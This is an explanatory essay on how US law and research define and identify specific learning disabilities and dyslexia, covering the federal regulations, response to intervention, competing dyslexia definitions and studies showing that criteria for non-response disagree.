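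In 2004 Congress amended the Individuals with Disabilities Education Act, the main US special education law. Under the amended law, nobody could require a school district to consider a discrepancy between a child's intellectual ability and achievement, but a district still could. A district could also use "a process that determines if the child responds to scientific, research-based intervention" as part of its evaluation. Congress added "appropriate" before "instruction" in the 1997 rule, which made the quality of the teaching a legal question for the first time. It also let districts spend up to 15% of their federal special education money on early help for children with no diagnosis.

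### The regulations clause by clause

The Department of Education issued detailed regulations under the Act in 2006. Under § 300.306(b) (Code of Federal Regulations, *Determination of eligibility*, 2013), a school must not find that a child has a disability if the determinant factor is a lack of appropriate instruction in reading or mathematics, or limited English. For reading, appropriate instruction includes five components listed in an earlier education law: awareness of the separate sounds in words, phonics, vocabulary, fluency and comprehension.

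This bar covers every category of disability in the Act, including those that have little to do with reading. It applies only if the child also does not otherwise meet the criteria for a disability, so a seven-year-old whose school taught reading badly can still get a diagnosis if she would have struggled under good teaching too. But nobody knows whether she would have until someone teaches her well, and the clause does not require the school to do that before it decides.

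Under Section 300.307, a state's criteria for identifying a learning disability must not require a severe discrepancy between IQ and achievement, must permit a process based on response to intervention, and may permit other research-based procedures. Districts must follow their state's criteria. The section does not require states to keep the discrepancy as an option, so a state can prohibit it.

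The test for a specific learning disability itself is in § 300.309, which eCFR's *Determining the existence of a specific learning disability* reproduces as it stood in August 2026. The school's team may find a disability if three conditions hold:

1. The child's achievement is inadequate for her age or for state grade-level standards in at least one of eight areas, when she has had appropriate instruction. (The eighth area, reading fluency, was new.)
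2. Either she does not make sufficient progress towards those standards in a process based on response to intervention, or she shows a "pattern of strengths and weaknesses" that the team judges relevant.
3. Neither finding results mainly from limited English, or from one of the causes that the definition of a specific learning disability already excludes, such as poor hearing or economic disadvantage.

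Paragraph (b) of the same section requires the team to consider data showing that qualified staff gave the child appropriate instruction in ordinary classes, before the referral or as part of it. The team must also consider records of repeated assessments, made at reasonable intervals and shared with the child's parents. These requirements apply whichever option in the second condition a school uses, so a district that never adopts RTI still has to produce the data.

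Paragraph (c) protects children from waiting indefinitely for an evaluation. The district must promptly ask the parents to consent to one when a child has made too little progress "after an appropriate period of time", or whenever someone refers the child for one. Schools did not always follow this rule.

### An exclusion rule and a diagnostic sign

Under the exclusion rule, a school may not diagnose a disability when poor teaching explains a child's low scores. Under the non-response criterion, a child's failure to progress in a good intervention counts as positive evidence that she has a disability. Every school must follow the exclusion rule, while the non-response criterion is an option that states must allow.

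Kavale and colleagues accept the exclusion rule but reject the non-response criterion. They recommend that the law require schools to try intervention before any evaluation for a learning disability, which is stricter than the current rule, and that a psychologist then make the diagnosis with cognitive and achievement tests. Children's response to intervention would determine who is evaluated but would not be used in the diagnosis.

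Showing that a child had good teaching removes one explanation for her low scores but leaves others, such as long illness, anxiety, poor hearing or an intervention that didn't suit her. To conclude from non-response that a child has a disability, a school has to assume that these other explanations are rare among children who don't respond, or check for each one.

The accuracy of a learning disability label depends on the quality of the intervention, as an invented example shows. Suppose 20 of a school's 100 struggling readers have a learning disability. The school gives all 100 a good intervention, and 90% of the children with a disability and 10% of the others make too little progress. The non-responders are then 18 children with a disability and 8 without, so the label is right for 69% of them. A second school with the same mix of readers follows the same procedure and would write the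 same sentence in a child's file, but its intervention is poor, and 95% of the children with a disability and 60% of the others make too little progress. Of its 67 non-responders, 19 have a disability, so the label is right for 28%.

So the non-response criterion is only as reliable as a school's compliance with the exclusion rule, and poor teaching has to be ruled out in the intervention as well as in ordinary lessons. The regulations require data on appropriate instruction "in regular education settings". They also require the small-group intervention to be scientific and research-based, but they don't separately require data showing that it was of good quality.

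### What the regulations leave open

None of these sections defines appropriate instruction precisely enough for schools to apply it consistently. The five components of reading cover what a curriculum should contain, but not how much time a child should spend on each or how well the teacher should teach it. Mathematics has no such list. A school could technically satisfy paragraph (b) by filing the name of a reputable reading programme and the teacher's certificate, although neither would show how well the child had been taught.

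Gresham's wording would have required more than the regulations do. He wanted treatments that were validated and "implemented with integrity". Integrity, also called fidelity in this literature, is the degree to which staff deliver an intervention as its designers intended. The regulations kept validation in the phrase "scientific, research-based", but their closest equivalent to integrity is "delivered by qualified personnel". A qualified teacher can still skip half the sessions, and the law does not require anything like the Albany team's review of taped sessions.

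The regulations also don't specify how long the teaching should last. An "appropriate period of time" could be eight weeks or two years, and "reasonable intervals" between assessments could mean weekly or once a term. The regulations set a target for progress, that the child should be on course to meet standards for her age or grade, but no method for deciding whether she is. Schools therefore had to choose their own tests and cut-offs.

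The people who judge all this are mostly school staff. Under § 300.308, the team consists of the child's parents, her regular teacher and other professionals, at least one of whom can carry out individual diagnostic examinations, such as a school psychologist or remedial reading teacher. The regular teacher belongs on the team because she knows the child's work best, but the team must decide whether the child had appropriate instruction, and she gave most of it. A parent who suspects that the teaching was poor has little evidence beyond the assessment records the school has sent home.

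Some of this vagueness is defensible, because reading research changes, schools differ, and a federal rule that fixed the number of weeks or named approved programmes would soon be out of date. Still, the law made the quality of teaching decisive and left schools to measure the quality of their own teaching.

### Remedial teaching or diagnosis?

Kavale and colleagues argue that RTI is ordinary remedial teaching and cannot diagnose anything. Since the 1980s many American schools had run "prereferral" programmes, in which teachers tried extra help before sending a child to special education. In their view RTI is a better-organised version of these programmes, with clearer interventions and more regular tests. They welcome it as such, but object to diagnosing a learning disability, without further evidence, in a child who hasn't responded.

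Kavale and colleagues illustrate their point with four case studies that Douglas and Lynn Fuchs published in 2005. One child was not at risk, two were at risk but responded to teaching, and one did not respond. After brief checks for intellectual disability and emotional disturbance, the procedure classified the fourth child as having a learning disability. Kavale and colleagues ask what sign of a learning disability anyone had found in that child. The federal definition describes a disorder in basic psychological processes, but nobody had measured any. The procedure had established only that the child could not yet read, which everyone knew at the start.

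The objection is correct about the definition, but it also applies to the method the critics prefer, which is to use the IQ-achievement discrepancy as the first marker of a learning disability. A gap between two scores doesn't measure a psychological process either, and the critics admit that the federal definition doesn't mention underachievement.

Kavale and colleagues also worry about "slow learners", children with IQs between about 70 and 85, who make up about 14% of pupils. These children read poorly and may well fail to respond to a few months of small-group teaching, but they do not have an intellectual disability. RTI cannot distinguish them from children with a specific learning disability. Kavale and colleagues argue that if the category is for *unexpected* failure, it should not include children who read about as well as their IQ would predict.

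Whether this counts against RTI depends on what the category is for. Charles Haynes, who helped lead a recent revision of the definition of dyslexia, gives the usual reply in *What a New Dyslexia Definition Could Mean for Schools* (Schwartz, 2025). He says that word-reading difficulties are much the same in people with low and high IQs, as the two meta-analyses of poor readers suggested. If the children have the same difficulty and need the same lessons, it is hard to see what a school gains by separating them. Kavale and colleagues can reply that money for special education is limited and that Congress set it aside for children with disabilities. That is a fair point about budgets, but it leaves the slow learners without help from either system.

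Kavale and colleagues make a more serious charge, that RTI cannot be shown to be wrong. They argue that a school that calls its intervention scientifically validated can put every failure down to the child, so no result would count against the intervention. The charge is sound if the school looks at one child at a time, but weaker if it compares that child with others in the same lessons. If most of them fail too, the school should suspect the lessons. The regulations do not require this comparison, but the data they ask for would often make it possible.

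In *What is Developmental Dyslexia?* (2018), the Oxford neuroscientist John Stein objects that researchers reason in a circle when they pick out children with weak phonological skills, train those skills, and call the children dyslexic if they improve. This assumes from the start that weak phonological skills cause dyslexia. This method would also miss children whose trouble is visual, and children whose phonological weakness is too severe for training to help.

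The procedure he describes reverses the American rule, under which the children who fail to improve are the ones with a disability. Both kinds of children he worries about would probably be non-responders in an American school, so that part of his objection does not apply there. But the American rule is open to a different kind of circularity, because if "learning disability" means only failing to learn from good teaching, the disability cannot explain the failure. A parent who asks why her son can't read and hears that he has a learning disability has learned only that the teaching didn't work.

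Stein also points out that researchers disagree about which interventions to use and what counts as success, and this objection is harder to answer. He proposes going back, for now, to diagnosing dyslexia by a discrepancy between reading and other abilities, together with a family history of reading trouble, until tests of visual and auditory processing can identify the cause directly. His proposal relies on his theory that certain large nerve cells develop abnormally in dyslexia, and he acknowledges that most of the field accepts the phonological theory he rejects.

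RTI's more careful defenders concede much of this. The National Research Center on Learning Disabilities, which the government funded to develop the approach, wrote in 2006 that RTI was insufficient as a sole criterion. Vaughn and Fuchs suggested that the two sides were partly arguing about different things. Supporters cared mostly about preventing reading failure, where most of the evidence was, while critics cared about keeping the diagnosis meaningful, which researchers had studied much less. The objections do little to weaken the exclusion rule, since even the critics want it. The non-response criterion is better understood as one piece of evidence than as a definition of the disability.

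### Patterns of strengths and weaknesses

The other option in § 300.309 uses the child's profile of scores. In the versions school psychologists have developed, the team looks for low achievement in one area, a weakness in a mental process that plausibly causes it, and normal abilities elsewhere. Dan, an invented example, scores 105 in reasoning and 103 in vocabulary, but 78 in hearing the separate sounds in words and 76 in word reading. Because his weakness with sounds could explain his poor reading, and both scores are well below the others, the team would conclude that a specific difficulty with sounds holds back his reading.

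Cognitive tests appeal to anyone who takes the federal definition literally, because they are meant to measure a psychological process. Kavale and colleagues favour them for that reason, and also because a child's cognitive profile could in principle show teachers what to work on. RTI can't do that, because weekly reading scores show only that a child is not learning.

The regulation requires much less than the psychologists' versions. The pattern can be in "performance, achievement, or both", relative to age, grade-level standards or intellectual development, and no test of a mental process is required. A child who is good at mathematics and bad at reading arguably shows such a pattern. So does a child whose reading is far below her IQ, which means the old discrepancy can still count under the new rules.

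A profile can't show that the teaching was adequate, either. A child who had an excellent mathematics teacher and a poor reading teacher will be strong in mathematics and weak in reading. Even Dan's low score for hearing sounds may partly reflect his lessons, since children get better at separating sounds as they learn to read. The evidence about teaching in paragraph (b) is therefore as necessary here as under RTI. Another problem is how accurately profiles identify the right children.

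### Medical and research definitions

Psychologists and doctors outside schools usually work from the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual*, the American Psychiatric Association's handbook of disorders. Its fifth edition, DSM-5, published in 2013, adopted a version of the same principle. To diagnose a specific learning disorder, a clinician must find that difficulties have persisted for at least six months despite interventions that target them. The clinician must also rule out other explanations, including inadequate teaching.

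DSM-5 specifies six months, where federal law specifies only an "appropriate period". It does not specify how many hours of help the child should receive in that time, or who should judge the quality of that help. A clinician seeing a child privately often has to rely on what the parents and school report. Six months would have been too short to identify the 19 children in the second Albany study who fell behind only after a full year of tutoring.

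Many states have used the International Dyslexia Association's definition of dyslexia in their own laws and guidelines. The 2002 version, which the California Department of Education quotes, described a weakness in the sound component of language that was often unexpected in relation to both "other cognitive abilities" and "the provision of effective classroom instruction". The association adopted a new definition on October 22, 2025, according to IDA Georgia's *2025 Definition of Dyslexia and Structured Literacy Infomap*. The new definition drops the comparison with other cognitive abilities but keeps the one with teaching, describing difficulties that "persist even with instruction that is effective for the individual's peers" (International Dyslexia Association, *2025 Dyslexia Definition Project*, 2025).

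The words "for the individual's peers" make it practical to judge whether the teaching is good enough, because the other children's progress shows whether it works and nobody has to rate the lessons. The International Dyslexia Association explains that comparison with national or state norms would be preferable in principle but could label a large share of the children in a weak school, while comparison with classmates picks out only those who are behind the rest. It adds that the word "persist" does not mean schools should wait for children to fail, since a school can see persistent difficulty in the first year of instruction and confirm it with a short period of extra teaching.

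The peer standard has difficulties in both very weak and very good schools. In a school where hardly anyone learns to read, the instruction is not effective for the child's peers, so a strict reading of the definition would allow no diagnosis, even for a child who would struggle anywhere. In a very good school, a child with a national score of 95 may be well behind classmates who average 110. The association partly guards against this by saying that people with dyslexia are at the lower end of the whole range of readers, but it leaves the cut-off to practitioners, researchers and policymakers. Poor lessons will also look effective if half the classmates learn phonics at home from parents or tutors.

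The association's explanation is also in some tension with federal law. It challenges the practice of refusing a dyslexia diagnosis to children with significant environmental risk, such as poverty or a mismatch between their language and the school's. The third condition in § 300.309 excludes learning problems that result mainly from those causes. The two can be compatible if a school asks whether disadvantage is the *main* cause and does not stop looking for dyslexia because a child is poor.

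In Britain, researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts vote on statements in successive rounds until they agree, to write another definition. Their study, *Toward a consensus on dyslexia*, included professionals from several disciplines. Literacy Gold's *Delphi Definition of Dyslexia 2025* (2025) reproduces the result, which describes attainment as weak in relation to age, "standard teaching and instruction", and the person's other attainments. "Standard" is a lower bar than "effective", because where the standard teaching is poor, a child can meet this definition without ever having had good lessons.

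### State rules and bills in Congress

Most states still allowed the discrepancy method after federal law stopped them from requiring it. Schwartz reports that 40 states let districts use it in the 2019–20 school year, although four of these planned to stop the following year. The National Center for Learning Disabilities' *August 2026 Policy News Round-Up* (2026) puts the number of states that discourage or prohibit it at 20, but the school counsellor Brent Florence writes in *The Senate Just Voted 20-2 to Rewrite How America Teaches Reading* (2026) that 27 bar it, including Florida, Ohio and South Carolina. Some of the difference may come from states that advise against the method but let districts use it. A child's diagnosis can still depend on which state she lives in.

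The revised dyslexia definition may push more states away from IQ tests, but it has no legal force of its own. California's guidelines still contain the 2002 wording, and the California Department of Education gives the new wording alongside it. The federally funded National Center on Improving Literacy (2026) tells diagnosticians that the new definition requires no single cognitive marker. The 2002 wording does not mention a 15-point gap between IQ and reading, so *Texas A&M expert helps shape updated definition of dyslexia* (Texas A&M Stories, 2026) overstates the change when it reports that the old definition required one.

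Congress is considering the READ Act, which would attach conditions to federal literacy grants to support early screening and evidence-based reading instruction. A Senate committee approved it on July 30, 2026 (Education Week, 2026). According to Florence, it would define the "science of reading" in federal law and stop grant money from paying for lessons that teach children to guess words from context or pictures. *Federal 'Science of Reading' Legislation Passes the House* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that in September the House passed a bill that would favour evidence-based reading instruction in some grants. These bills concern grants, not diagnosis, but a statutory description of good reading instruction would give parents and school teams something to compare a child's lessons with.

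The same Senate committee approved a dyslexia bill that takes the opposite approach. The *21st Century Dyslexia Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would make dyslexia a separate category of disability and define it as "an unexpected difficulty in reading" in someone with "the intelligence to be a much better reader". Senator Bill Cassidy introduced the bill a week before the International Dyslexia Association adopted a definition that doesn't mention intelligence. The committee sent the bill to the full Senate without amendment on August 5, 2026 (U.S. Congress, *21st Century Dyslexia Act*, 2026).

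The definitions differ in what they compare a child's reading with:

| Definition | Teaching | Intelligence or other abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Federal regulations, 2006 | Team must consider data on appropriate instruction | States may allow a comparison with IQ but not require a severe discrepancy |
| DSM-5, 2013 | Difficulties last six months despite targeted help | Intellectual disability ruled out |
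| International Dyslexia Association, 2002 | Often unexpected given effective classroom instruction | Often unexpected given other cognitive abilities |
| International Dyslexia Association, 2025 | Persists with instruction that is effective for peers | Not mentioned |
| British Delphi definition, 2025 | Weak relative to standard teaching | Weak relative to other attainments |
| Senate dyslexia bill, 2025 | Not mentioned | Intelligence to be a much better reader |

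The Council for Exceptional Children, a professional body for special education, says the bill defines dyslexia by the IQ discrepancy model. The bill doesn't mention IQ tests or set a gap, but a school would probably need something similar to show that a child has the intelligence to read much better. After the vote, a group of organisations called the definition inconsistent with current science in a joint statement, the National Center for Learning Disabilities' *Disability Rights Organization's Statement in Response to the Committee Vote* (2026). Supporters of "unexpected" also have a case. Bennett Shaywitz of Yale argues, in Schwartz, that a cut-off on reading tests alone would miss gifted children with dyslexia.

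A committee aide defended the word "unexpected" with the example of a child who suffered brain damage in an accident. The aide said that this child's reading difficulty is expected, so help designed for dyslexia would not benefit her. The same reasoning would apply to a child whom nobody has taught to read, since her difficulty is expected too. But the bill bases the expected reading level on intelligence alone, so a bright child who has been badly taught fits its definition.

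The general prohibition in § 300.306(b) would still protect her, because it applies to every disability in the Act. She would probably lose the more specific protections, which are the data on teaching, the repeated assessments and the option of using response to intervention. These belong to the rules for specific learning disability, and the bill would take dyslexia out of that category. Unless the Department of Education wrote new rules, schools could diagnose dyslexia without the evidence about teaching that they now have to consider.

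## Deciding which children have not responded: criteria that disagree

Federal law leaves states and districts to decide how much progress under intervention is enough, and many have not decided. *RTI May Fall Short in Flagging Certain Students* (Samuels, 2017) quotes Jose Martín, a lawyer who represents school districts, as calling it "completely unclear" how much response would show that a child does not have a learning disability. It also reports that 29 of 31 state directors of special education surveyed had no policy on how long a child could spend in intervention before a full evaluation. One district required 10 school days, and another allowed 150.

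Researchers have to be more explicit, because they can't publish a count of non-responders without defining them. They have used several definitions, which often pick out different children.

### Four criteria and one child

Barth, Stuebing and colleagues (2008), in *Agreement among response to intervention criteria for identifying responder status*, describe the main criteria. Under each, a child is a non-responder if:

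1. Final score below a norm: after the intervention, she scores below a set percentile of a national sample, such as the 30th.
2. Final score below a benchmark: she misses a fixed target, such as reading 40 words a minute at the end of first grade, however many other children also miss it.
3. Slope below peers: her rate of learning, which is the slope of a straight line through her repeated scores, is a set distance below the average for a comparison group. (The Albany study's ranking of tutored children by slope was a version of this.)
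4. Dual discrepancy: both her level and her slope are below those of the comparison group.

The case for dual discrepancy is that a child who is behind but catching up quickly is benefiting from the lessons, and a child who is learning slowly but already reads adequately may not need them.

Ella, an invented first-grader, has had ten weeks of small-group teaching. Every Friday she reads aloud for a minute, and her teacher counts the words she gets right. Her scores are 30, 33, 29, 34, 32, 35, 33, 37, 34 and 38, and the best-fitting line rises by 0.72 words a week. Suppose the 30th percentile nationally is 36 words and the school's benchmark is 40. Her classmates average 47 words, with a standard deviation of 12, and gain 1.5 words a week, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The school sets its cut-offs one standard deviation below the class average, at 35 words and 1.0 word a week.

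| Criterion | Cut-off | Ella | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final score below a norm | 36 words | 38 | Has responded |
| Final score below a benchmark | 40 words | 38 | Has not responded |
| Slope below peers | 1.0 word a week | 0.72 | Has not responded |
| Dual discrepancy | 35 words and 1.0 word a week | 38 and 0.72 | Has responded |

Each of the four verdicts is correct by its own criterion. Ella reads better than 30% of first-graders in the country, she has missed the target, and she is learning more slowly than her classmates but is not yet far behind them. A small change in her last test score could also have changed the verdicts. If she had slept badly and read 34 words, all four criteria would have made her a non-responder, whereas if she had read 41, only the slope criterion would have.

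### Studies that compared the criteria

Studies of agreement usually report kappa, which measures how much more two criteria agree than they would by chance, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The correction for chance matters because most children are not in difficulty. Two criteria that each flagged 10% of children at random would agree on 82% of all children. If they agree on 91%, kappa is (.91 − .82) / (1 − .82) = .5.

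Barth and colleagues reanalysed an experiment with 399 first-graders in six Texas schools, of whom 298 were at risk of reading failure and 101 were typical readers from the same classrooms. The experiment gave 184 of the at-risk children 40 minutes of extra teaching a day, in groups of three, for 30 weeks. The researchers then defined non-response in about thirty ways, by varying the test, the criterion and the cut-off. The proportion of non-responders ranged from 2% to 70%. (The highest figures partly reflect the comparison group, since the typical readers in these schools read very well.)

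Of 808 comparisons between definitions, only 136, or about one in six, reached a kappa of .40, which the researchers took as the minimum acceptable agreement. Some comparisons had little chance of reaching it because they paired a lenient cut-off with a strict one. But agreement was also poor when both definitions used the same cut-off. Among the measures of growth, only 8 of 186 such comparisons reached .40.

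Even the high agreement rates in this study mostly reflected agreement about children who were doing well. Two word-reading tests from the same battery, both with the strictest cut-off, classified 98% of the children the same way, but both tests flagged only 36% of the children whom at least one flagged. Definitions agreed well about non-responders only when they used the same test. A dual discrepancy and a benchmark based on the same one-minute reading passages had a kappa of .88, but comparing them is close to comparing a test with itself.

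*Examining Agreement and Longitudinal Stability Among Traditional and RTI-Based Definitions* (Brown Waesche et al., 2011) compared four definitions: low achievement, low growth, dual discrepancy and the older idea of unexpectedly low achievement. It used data on 288,114 children in first to third grade, with cut-offs from the 3rd to the 25th percentile. Agreement was poor to moderate, and it was worst between unexpectedly low achievement and the other three. The sample is too large for the disagreement to come from a few unusual schools. Children who met a definition in one year often no longer met it one or two years later, especially under the low-growth definition.

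*Agreement and Coverage of Indicators of Response to Intervention* (Fletcher, Stuebing and Barth, 2014) is the most useful study for explaining why the criteria disagree. After a Tier 2 intervention, final-score benchmarks identified 104 non-responders and 85 responders. Single measures tended to miss many of the 104, and pairs of measures showed only poor to fair agreement about who had not responded. The researchers then simulated pairs of tests, varying their reliability, correlation, cut-offs, norms and sample size, and agreement as measured by kappa was again generally low. They concluded that it may be unrealistic to expect excellent agreement between two correlated tests if either contains even a little error.

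### Where the disagreement comes from

Measurement error alone can produce a lot of disagreement. Suppose two tests measure exactly the same skill but correlate at only .8 because of measurement error, and each flags the lowest-scoring 100 of 1,000 children. If scores follow a bell curve, both tests flag 56 children, and each flags 44 that the other doesn't. Kappa is about .5. Many of the 88 disputed children are close to the cut-off, where a few points change whether a child is flagged.

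Different cut-offs can reduce agreement as much as measurement error does. If two schools use the same perfect test, but one flags the lowest 10% of children and the other the lowest 25%, they classify 150 of every 1,000 children differently, and kappa is again .5. Barth and colleagues found that the cut-off affected who counted as a non-responder more than anything else did. Schools could remove this source of disagreement by adopting a common cut-off, but they could still choose the wrong one.

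Even with better tests and common cut-offs, people would still disagree about what reading is. At the end of the year in the Texas study, 4% of the children failed only the test of reading comprehension. Another 14% failed only the benchmark for reading passages aloud, although the researchers suspected that this benchmark was badly set. A few could sound out made-up words but failed everything else. These children have different problems, so a school that tests only one skill will miss some of them.

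Slope is harder to measure than level because, like the gap between IQ and reading scores, it depends on differences between scores and so picks up error from all of them. The standard error of Ella's slope is about 0.2 words a week. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.25 to 1.2, which includes the cut-off of 1.0, so ten weeks of testing are not enough to tell whether she is learning too slowly. Her scores are also unusually tidy for the sake of the example, typically about 2 words from the line. If they were typically 6 words away, the standard error would be about 0.7 words a week, which is more than the difference between an average child's slope and the cut-off. This imprecision may be why low growth was the least stable definition in the large study.

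### How many findings would be wrong

As Shepard's invented figures showed, when a disability is rare, a fallible test can be wrong about most of the children it labels. The share of labels that are wrong depends on three quantities. The base rate is the proportion of children who have a disability. Sensitivity is the proportion of those children whom the criterion flags. Specificity is the proportion of children without a disability whom it does not flag. The table shows 1,000 children with a base rate of 5%, a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

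| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a disability | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Has no disability | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The criterion flags 135 children, and 40 of them have a disability, so its positive predictive value is 30%. Its negative predictive value, the proportion of unflagged children who have no disability, is 99%. That is much less impressive than it sounds, because 95% of all the children have no disability. *A Misuse of IQ Scores* makes the same point with a base rate of 10%, at which a clinician who never diagnosed anyone would be right about 90% of the time.

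Identifying every child with a disability would raise the positive predictive value only from 30% to 34%. Raising specificity from 90% to 95% would bring it to 46%, because most wrong findings come from the large group of children without a disability.

Published estimates for school screening are in the same range. In *The practical utility of genetic screening in school settings*, Shero, van Dijk and colleagues (2021) simulated progress-monitoring tests that correlated with end-of-year achievement at .40, .55 or .70. They give this as the realistic range of correlations. They counted a child as having a learning disability if her end-of-year score was in the lowest 10%. The positive predictive values were 21.9%, 27.8% and 34.5%. By their figures, the screen flagged about a fifth of all children, and the best test missed roughly three in ten of those who later scored in the lowest 10%.

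If the 135 flagged children in the table get only extra reading lessons, the 95 false alarms do little harm. Barth and colleagues think that at this stage it is probably worse to miss a struggling child than to help one who doesn't need it, provided the school can afford the lessons. A false finding of disability is more serious, because it can lead to a label and years of special education.

Checking twice, as Shepard advised, can eliminate many false alarms. Suppose the school reassesses the 135 children after the lessons, as accurately as before and with errors unrelated to the first ones. It would flag 32 of the 40 children with a disability and 9 or 10 of the 95 without, so about 77% of the flagged children would have a disability. But it would miss 18 of the 50 children with a disability, up from 10 after the first assessment. Errors in schools are also often related, since a child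 with poor class teaching may get poor small-group teaching too.

### No independent test of disability

This arithmetic assumes that someone knows which 50 children have a disability. In medicine, researchers can often check a quick test against a slower and more accurate one, such as a biopsy, but no such test exists for learning disabilities. Fletcher and Miciak (2019), in *The Identification of Specific Learning Disabilities*, write that there is "no litmus test", and that we can know a learning disability only through how we measure it. *When, How, and If Intelligence Testing Matters for Academic Achievement* also finds no method the field accepts as a gold standard.

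The criteria disagree partly because reading ability is continuous. Fletcher and Miciak compare it to blood pressure, which has no natural threshold between healthy and high. Doctors can choose a threshold by looking at who later becomes ill, but the later outcome for a poor reader is mostly more poor reading. The criteria also disagree because the definition of a learning disability requires ruling out other causes of low achievement, which no reading test can do, however accurate.

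Studies that report accuracy therefore need a substitute for a true diagnosis. Shero and colleagues use a low score at the end of the year, because in their view nobody can test a diagnosis of learning disability scientifically. Their predictive values show how well one reading measure predicts another. A child whose school taught her badly all year would score low on both, and the study would count her as correctly identified.

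The Learning Disabilities Association of America objected in a white paper that RTI has no "true positive" and no agreed way of measuring response, according to the summary in *Processing Strengths and Weaknesses for LD Identification* (Miciak, 2015). The objection is correct, but the association's preferred method, looking for a pattern of cognitive strengths and weaknesses, has no independently confirmed cases either.

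Researchers can still test whether a classification is useful. Fletcher and Miciak argue that if a criterion identifies a real group, its members should differ from other poor readers in ways the criterion didn't measure, such as brain activity, later progress or response to further teaching. In the second Albany project, for example, gains during first grade predicted reading two years later. Such evidence can favour one criterion over another, but it can't show that any particular child has a disability.

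### The strengths-and-weaknesses method on known non-responders

Some experts want schools to identify which non-responders have a disability by looking for a pattern of strengths and weaknesses after RTI. Miciak and his colleagues tried two versions of this method with 139 middle-school pupils who had scored below 90 on at least one of three reading tests after a Tier 2 intervention. The cross-battery approach looks for a profile like that of Dan, whose only weaknesses were in reading and in hearing sounds. The concordance/discordance model requires the weak academic skill to match a related cognitive weakness and differ clearly from a cognitive strength.

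Under the cross-battery approach, 17% of the pupils qualified with a cut-off of 85 for low achievement, and 25% with a cut-off of 90. Under the concordance/discordance model, the figures were 29.5% and 47.5%. Kappa between the two methods ranged from −.04 to .31, so at worst they agreed slightly less often than they would by chance. *Patterns of processing strengths and weaknesses for LD identification*, a dissertation on the same pupils, tried more cut-offs and found kappas of up to .56.

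Advocates of the method would expect many non-responders not to qualify, because they want to separate pupils with a specific disability from those who do badly at most things. A score of 90 is also the 25th percentile, so some of the 139 were not especially poor readers. The low rates alone therefore don't discredit the method, but the disagreement between the versions is harder to defend. In a second group of 206 pupils, the versions agreed on 111, when chance alone would have produced about 100 agreements. The results also depended on the choice of tests. Miciak applied the concordance/discordance model twice to 177 second-graders who had not responded to Tier 2, using different but supposedly equivalent achievement tests. Only 36 children qualified on both sets of tests, and 49 more qualified on just one.

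If the pattern identified a distinct group, those pupils might respond differently to teaching. Miciak reports 39 comparisons of pupils' progress in an intensive reading programme, based on either the methods' verdicts or the individual requirements behind them. Only four were statistically significant, and only one explained more than 1% of the differences in final scores, whereas scores before the programme explained 53% to 69%. Adding the cognitive measure from that one comparison to pupils' starting scores reduced wrong predictions of who would pass a reading cut-off from 152 to 147 in 1,000.

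Part of the trouble may be that uneven profiles are common. *A Misuse of IQ Scores* cites an analysis of more than 7,000 people, chosen to represent the US population, in which 37% had both the academic and the cognitive weakness that the most widely used version requires. (The method has further requirements, so far fewer would qualify in the end.)

Researchers can avoid the problem of the missing standard by simulating children whose true profiles they know. The table compares the results of one such simulation, which Miciak describes, with the figures for progress monitoring.

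| Method | What counts as a correct finding | Correct share of findings |
|---|---|---|
| Progress monitoring (Shero and colleagues) | End-of-year score in the lowest 10% | 22% to 35% |
| Cross-battery approach (Miciak) | Child truly has the required profile | 52% (353 of 678) |
| Discrepancy/consistency method (Miciak) | Child truly has the required profile | 25% (89 of 362) |
| Concordance/discordance model (Miciak) | Child truly has the required profile | 2% (25 of 1,558) |

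The rows don't form a ranking, because predicting a low score and detecting a hidden profile are different tasks with different base rates. But the last three rows weaken the case for the method even if the profile is assumed to be a real disability, because the tests are poor at identifying the children who have it.

Dawn Flanagan, who helped develop the cross-battery approach, and Joel Schneider objected that a similar critical study had applied the criteria wrongly and relied on single subtests, which measure an ability less well than several combined. *A Misuse of IQ Scores* reports that the critics repeated their analysis with combined scores and got much the same result. A separate simulation found modest gains in accuracy from adding tests. A full cross-battery assessment already takes at least 14 subtests, so a school would have to weigh such gains against time that staff could spend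 teaching.

### Several indicators, confidence intervals and hybrid models

Almost everyone who has studied these criteria recommends using more than one measure. How a school combines the measures matters as much as how many it uses. In the Texas study, half the children failed at least one of five end-of-year tests, but only 4% failed all five. Barth and colleagues suggest testing only word reading, fluency and comprehension, which would have flagged 10% of the children. They would use progress monitoring to decide who moves between tiers, and standardised tests, which are more reliable, at the end of the year to help decide who has a disability.

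Shero and colleagues simulated using genetic scores as a second indicator. In one case, they combined their best progress-monitoring test with a genetic score that explains 10% of the differences in achievement. When a school flags children who are low on either measure, 24% of the flagged children have very low achievement, compared with 42% when it flags only those who are low on both. But under the stricter rule, the share of unflagged children who do not have very low achievement falls from 97% to 90%, so the school misses more children who need help.

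Confidence intervals at least show the uncertainty. A child who scores 88 on a test with a reliability of .90 has a 95% interval of about 79 to 97, so the school learns little from her falling below a cut-off of 90. It is usually sensible to keep teaching her and test again, and she loses little by this if the teaching is good. *Longitudinal Stability of Reading Difficulties* followed children from second to sixth grade and found that measurement error and single cut-offs exaggerated how many moved in or out of the poor-reader group, although some children still moved after the researchers had allowed for both.

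Another option is to require that the difficulty last. *Specificity, Co-Occurrence, and Growth* counts children as having a reading or mathematics disability only if they score below the cut-off in two or more school years. This excludes many children who scored low because of a bad day or a bad teacher. The rule is reasonable in research, but a school that followed it strictly would not identify any child with a real disability until the child had failed for a second year.

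"Hybrid model" refers to two different proposals. The National Center on Improving Literacy's *The Critical Role of Instructional Response for Identifying Dyslexia* (2026) summarises a version by Miciak and Fletcher, in which the school documents low reading achievement, an inadequate response to good teaching, and the factors that might rule out a disability. This closely follows the structure of the federal regulations. It also means that non-response alone can't decide the matter. Fletcher and Miciak say the law forbids relying on it alone, because a fixed cut-off for response would be a single criterion. The model does not settle how to measure response, so the criteria for an inadequate response still disagree.

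The other hybrid counts symptoms, as in psychiatric diagnosis. In *Inhibition, Updating Working Memory, and Shifting Predict Reading Disability Symptoms*, Daucourt, Schatschneider and colleagues (2018) count how many of four symptoms a child has: low word reading, word reading that is low for the child's verbal ability, reading comprehension worse than listening comprehension, and a dual discrepancy. Earlier studies they cite, including a simulation, found that such models give more stable classifications than any single criterion, and that they are most stable with a lenient cut-off at the 25th percentile.

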